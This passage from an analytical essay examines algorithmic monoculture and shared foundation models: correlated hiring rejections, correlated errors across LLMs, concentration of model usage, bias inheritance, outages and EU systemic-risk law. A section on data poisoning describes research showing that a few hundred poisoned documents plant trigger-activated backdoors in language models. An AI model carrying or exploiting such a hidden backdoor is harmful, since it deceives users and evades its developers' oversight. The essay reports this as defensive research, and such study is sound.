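Employers' use of identical classifiers can explain only a little of this. Forty-two classifiers were in use at more than one company, but very few applicants were assessed by the same one twice. A likelier cause is that pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days, so different classifiers were scoring the same performance.

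For comparison, the team used an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that data, the rate of rejection everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive to centralized screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline's team designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs, and that alone would make employers agree more often than chance. The pymetrics records contain no separate measure of ability, so nobody can say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the work well.

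Because the classifiers always give the same answer to the same input, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52, so no one was shut out completely. The team then simulated people applying more widely than they really had, but only for positions linked to their own by shared applicants. Monoculture made their search longer, as they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, whereas independent decisions would have required 10.

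The study also found that averages across employers can hide unequal treatment of groups. American regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all applications combined, no racial group fell below that line. But about 11 per cent of individual positions had a statistically significant shortfall of that size for Black applicants, and those positions received 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications.

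### Does monoculture leave more people without jobs?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that it does not. Raghavan had helped to prove the two-firm result, but here he and the philosopher Brian Hedden mostly defend monoculture. Suppose 100 people want 90 jobs and the firms fill every post. Ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Once a firm has hired the person at the top of the shared list, the next firm takes the runner-up, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. Using different algorithms changes which ten people go without a job, and could even leave out someone who was every firm's second choice.

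They also doubt that monoculture makes a whole social group more likely to be shut out. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a single shared algorithm is sure to exclude that group, but a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that extreme, a single shared algorithm is sure not to exclude any group, but a mixture still could by chance.

Creel has a different view of what people lose. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, she holds that an applicant has had a chance at a job only if a human considers the application. When every firm uses the same screening tool, the same people are screened out everywhere, and no human considers their applications. She argues that they could reasonably object if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion, and she prefers that individual firms add some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan reply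 that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season. They add that being considered is often worth little to someone who does not get the job.

The hiring study measured who reaches a human recruiter, which is what matters on Creel's view. It did not track who got jobs, so it neither confirms nor refutes the point about the number of jobs.

That point is persuasive for hiring, but it depends on there being a fixed number of places, each held by only one person. Hedden and Raghavan think lending and university admissions are similar to hiring, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. If a hospital's software misses a patient's illness, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Many of the uses anticipated in the Stanford report are more like diagnosis than hiring.

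Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that each made their own estimate hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. A shared algorithm can also stop learning, because if a good candidate gets a poor score early on and everyone trusts the score, nobody finds out that it was wrong. They call this objection "perhaps the most compelling".

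They propose combining algorithms. When the simulated firms all used the average of their separate estimates, they did better than when they shared a single estimate or each used their own, because every decision drew on all the information. It is less clear whether anyone could do this in practice. Somebody would have to collect the judgements of every firm's recruiters, and if the recruiters still have to assess every applicant, there is little reason to build the algorithm.

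### Similar mistakes from different models

Using many algorithms helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do. In one set of results, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

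Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their developers and architectures differed. Competition between developers may therefore produce less diversity as models improve. Part of the explanation could be that some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a more accurate model would avoid the obvious mistakes but still make the plausible ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

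Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how attractive the wrong options were. They tested 38 newer models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. On their scale for shared failure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum possible. They also measured how similar the models' writing was, by checking how much common structure a file-compression program could find in their answers to open-ended prompts. The pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.17 for shared failure, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09. Models therefore still share mistakes after the correction, but the effect is much smaller than the 60 per cent figure suggests.

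*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a stronger effect in forecasting, but on weaker evidence. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. All the questions had already been resolved, some as early as 2019, so the models could have learned the answers in training. Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the correlation was 0.78. This filter cannot identify questions whose answers only one or two of the models had learned in training.

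The study's definition of error is a bigger problem. An error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. If two forecasters picked numbers between 0 and 1 at random, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75 on questions that split evenly between yes and no. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore little evidence that the models share mistakes.

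Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated models would affect a job market, using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with only 0.3 per cent if each firm had picked applicants independently at random. Some of the 20 per cent may have been unsuited to the job. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, 75 per cent would have got no interview.

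The results changed when each firm in the simulation had exactly one post to fill. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. The firms did worst in that case. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models had more errors in common than models picked at random, but their extra accuracy was worth more to the firms than the lost diversity.

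## Do shared models create single points of failure?

A single point of failure needs a shared component, which may be a model's weights (its trained parameters), the data used to train them, or the company that runs the model. Two models can make the same mistakes without sharing any component. Bommasani and colleagues used "single point of failure" loosely enough to cover at least three kinds of failure.

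| Failure | What the applications share | Evidence that would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited defect | The weights | The same fault before and after adaptation | Repair the base model, or correct each adaptation |
| Attack on the base model | The weights or their training data | Planted behaviour that survives adaptation | Screen the data and search the model for hidden behaviour |
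| Outage or withdrawal | The provider | Applications that stop working | A second provider, or a copy that the customer can run |

An application can be exposed to one kind of failure and safe from another. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can still use it when the developer's servers go down, but its copy keeps every flaw, including those the developer has fixed in newer versions.

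### How concentrated is use?

The argument's first premise is that many applications depend on a few models. Nobody has a full count of applications, but companies that route requests to models from many developers now publish usage figures. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives figures for one such service in July 2026. The four largest frontier developers received 89 per cent of spending, and Anthropic alone received 65 per cent. Anthropic processed 30 per cent of tokens, the Chinese company DeepSeek about 25, OpenAI 13 and Google 11, so these four companies processed nearly four-fifths of the text. A single cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, processed almost a fifth.

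DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and run them. Such models had about a third of the traffic on another routing service, OpenRouter, at the end of 2025, according to *State of AI* (2026). On Vercel's service, their share of tokens rose from 11 per cent in April 2026 to 36 per cent in July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) put their August share at 56 per cent of tokens but only 14 per cent of estimated spending, and heise online (2026) reported in October that their token share had passed 70 per cent. This growth did not necessarily spread use more widely, since Vercel's July figure for open-weight models counted just four developers, all Chinese.

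Results differ in other samples. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reported that open-weight models rose from 7.3 to 30.9 per cent of tokens between July and November among business customers of the data company Databricks, counting only models that Databricks hosts itself. In an earlier survey of large companies by the investment firm a16z, OpenAI took about 56 per cent of spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that a16z has invested in OpenAI. The leading company varies by sample, but one company took more than half of the spending in both the survey and Vercel's data.

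Fine-tuning is even more concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and counted the new models that people had adapted from each. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 1 per cent of new adaptations in January 2024. By February 2026, its share had risen to 69 per cent, while that of Meta's Llama had fallen from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent. However, Qwen's third generation alone contains 66 models, which do not necessarily share every flaw.

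*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found the opposite trend. The share of open-model downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20 per cent to more than half by 2025. Both findings can be true, because a small developer's popular model may be an adapted version of Qwen. In that case, counting developers would hide the fact that their models share a common base.

Applications also switch models quickly. In July, 81 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's service went to models that had not been there six months earlier. By November, the half-life of a model on the service was about six weeks (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*). Steinhardt worried that dependence would keep known flaws in place. This turnover makes that less likely for any one set of weights, but it does less about flaws in the training data, which a developer may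 reuse for the next model. It also means a new model can carry a lot of traffic before outsiders have had much time to examine it.

The first premise therefore holds up well for companies and model families. It is weaker for individual models, whose dominance tends to be brief.

### Do adapted models inherit defects?

Early experiments on the second premise gave mixed results. In 2022 Ryan Steed and colleagues tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that social biases learned in pretraining reappear in the adapted model. In a language model of BERT's generation, they found that bias before fine-tuning predicted little of the bias afterwards, and that the fine-tuning data explained more. The same year, Hadi Salman and colleagues found that biases in image models could persist through fine-tuning even when the new training data did not contain them.

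In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues traced a different kind of defect. Many models that answer questions about pictures use CLIP to turn the picture into numbers, which a language model then interprets. Tong's team collected pairs of images that people could easily tell apart but that CLIP represented as nearly identical, and asked the question-answering models about the differences. The models often answered wrongly. Those built on CLIP tended to struggle with the same kinds of visual detail as CLIP itself, since their language models could hardly report differences that were missing from their input.

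Those studies cover older models, mostly after further training. Many applications now adapt a model by prompt alone, so those built on the same model run the same weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) at Apple studied this case using four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. They gave the models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The nurse phoned the engineer because he was late", and checked which occupation each model matched to the pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it for "he" than for "she".

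They measured this twice, once from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations and once from its answers to a written question. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 for every model. It stayed at 0.90 or above when the team put worked examples in the prompt and varied how stereotyped they were. None of the prompts designed to reduce bias worked consistently across models and tasks. An earlier version, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), found a strong correlation even after the researchers told the model to be fair.

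A high correlation means that the same occupations are biased in the same direction, but the bias can still shrink. When the researchers switched to a written question, average bias fell from 22 per cent to 10 per cent in the largest Llama model, but only from 29 to 28 per cent in Falcon. An application built on the largest Llama model would therefore inherit the pattern of its gender bias, though perhaps less than half the amount. In a separate question-answering test, the correlations were weaker for some other traits, falling as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

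One of Apple's results suggests that fine-tuning, like prompting, can pass on a base model's defects. When the team compared base models with versions that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation between their biases was above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure of bias throughout their study, and suggest that earlier researchers may have found little transfer because they used different measures before and after adaptation. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning on a narrow task, as Steed's team did, changes a model's biases more than general instruction training does.

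A defect in the shared weights may or may not do harm, depending on what users ask and on any checks around the model. Apple's results for prompting fit the earlier finding in *Picking on the Same Person* that lighter adaptation led to more uniform failures. The claim that adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw is still too strong, but it is most nearly true of prompted applications, which were only beginning to appear in 2021.

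### Does poisoning reach the applications?

Later work suggests that data poisoning is easier than it seemed in 2021. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

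The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish. A few hundred documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

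The experiments did not show that such a backdoor survives adaptation. Souly and colleagues did not give their poisoned models the further training that developers normally use to make a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues describe earlier evidence on persistence as inconclusive. One study found that a gibberish backdoor could survive later training, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but those backdoors had not been planted during pretraining.

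The team also poisoned fine-tuning data, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the total. An attack at that stage affects whoever uses the fine-tuned model. The damage could be limited to one company's customers, but if the attack hits the developer of the base model, it affects the customers of every company that builds on it. For pretraining, the first half of the argument for a single point of failure is strong, but the second half is untested. The choke-point reply also applies to pretraining, because customers could not screen that data themselves.

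### Outages and withdrawals

An outage of a shared model can disrupt the applications built on it, even if they inherit none of its defects. Schoon (2026) reports in *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage* that Anthropic confirmed a partial outage of several Claude services on 29 September 2026. According to Jones (2026), in *Claude Outage Disrupts AI Services, Raises Crypto Concerns*, it also hit customers who reach Claude through its programming interface, and so affected other companies' products. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) gives the duration as about two hours. These accounts establish that a shared service failed, but they don't measure how many applications stopped or what the outage cost anyone.

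A second provider protects well against this kind of failure. Suppose each of two providers is down for two hours in a 30-day month, at unrelated times. On average, both would be down together for 720 × (2/720)² hours, or about 20 seconds a month. This estimate holds only if the second provider can absorb the first one's customers and the two don't depend on the same data centre. A second model protects less well against mistaken answers, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

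A government order can also lead a company to take a model offline. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic took its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after an American export-control order. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the order gave no specific national security concerns. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for all users, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

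In Vercel's data, daily use of Fable 5 afterward returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel concluded that the work had returned with different customers. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only in the week of the order, so many of July's users would have been new in any case. Few applications can have come to depend on the model within days, so this was a much weaker test of withdrawal than an order against a model that thousands of products had used for a year would be.

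Customers of a routing service can change models by editing one line, and Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. Companies that don't use such a service will probably find switching harder. They may have tuned their prompts to one model, or may need to repeat safety tests before using another. Open-weight models provide a further fallback, since nobody can switch off a copy that a customer has downloaded. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate that these models trail the best closed models by about four months, which is a small loss for many tasks. However, the developer also cannot recall a downloaded copy if it turns out to be faulty.

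### Systemic risk in European law

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition adds that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the chain of companies from the model's developer to those that build and sell products with it.

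High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation for the amount is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Training the largest model in the poisoning experiments took about a five-hundredth of the threshold.

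A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as size, benchmark performance and number of users. A model's reach is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Developers of designated models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began to apply in August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

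Like the Stanford argument, the definition has one part about what models can do and another about how widely the effects spread. High-impact capabilities overlap with emergence, but the Act's criterion is how powerful a capability is, whether or not anyone designed it. The computing threshold partly addresses the report's third premise by allowing action before anyone has a full list of what a model can do. It is a crude solution because a model of any size can develop an unexpected flaw.

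Reach and spread along the value chain are closer to homogenization, but a count of registered businesses does not show whether they use the model for anything important or could easily replace it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not register. The computing threshold also misses many models that people build on. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads they tracked. By the approximation above, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 200 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, and Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for Qwen3. The Commission would have to designate such a model on other grounds.

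The Act deals more directly with defects and attacks than with outages, because the risk has to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and a server can fail regardless of what its model can do.

The European Parliament's 2023 version of the law used Stanford's term "foundation model", but the final text replaced it with "general-purpose AI model". Parliament's use of the term is not evidence that the report's argument shaped the definition of systemic risk.

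### Common models in finance

Financial regulators have long worried about institutions that all fail together. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used AI model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. Such a weakness would be an inherited defect in the Stanford report's sense. The committee also considered disruption at a supplier that many firms rely on. It presented these as scenarios to prepare for and did not claim that shared AI models had already caused a crisis.

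The committee's third concern is that if many firms use similar models to trade, they may take similar positions and then sell at the same time when markets fall, making the fall worse. This could happen without a defect or an outage, even if each model gave its own firm sensible advice. Repairing the base model would not help, because there may be nothing wrong with it, and a second supplier would help only if its model gave different advice.
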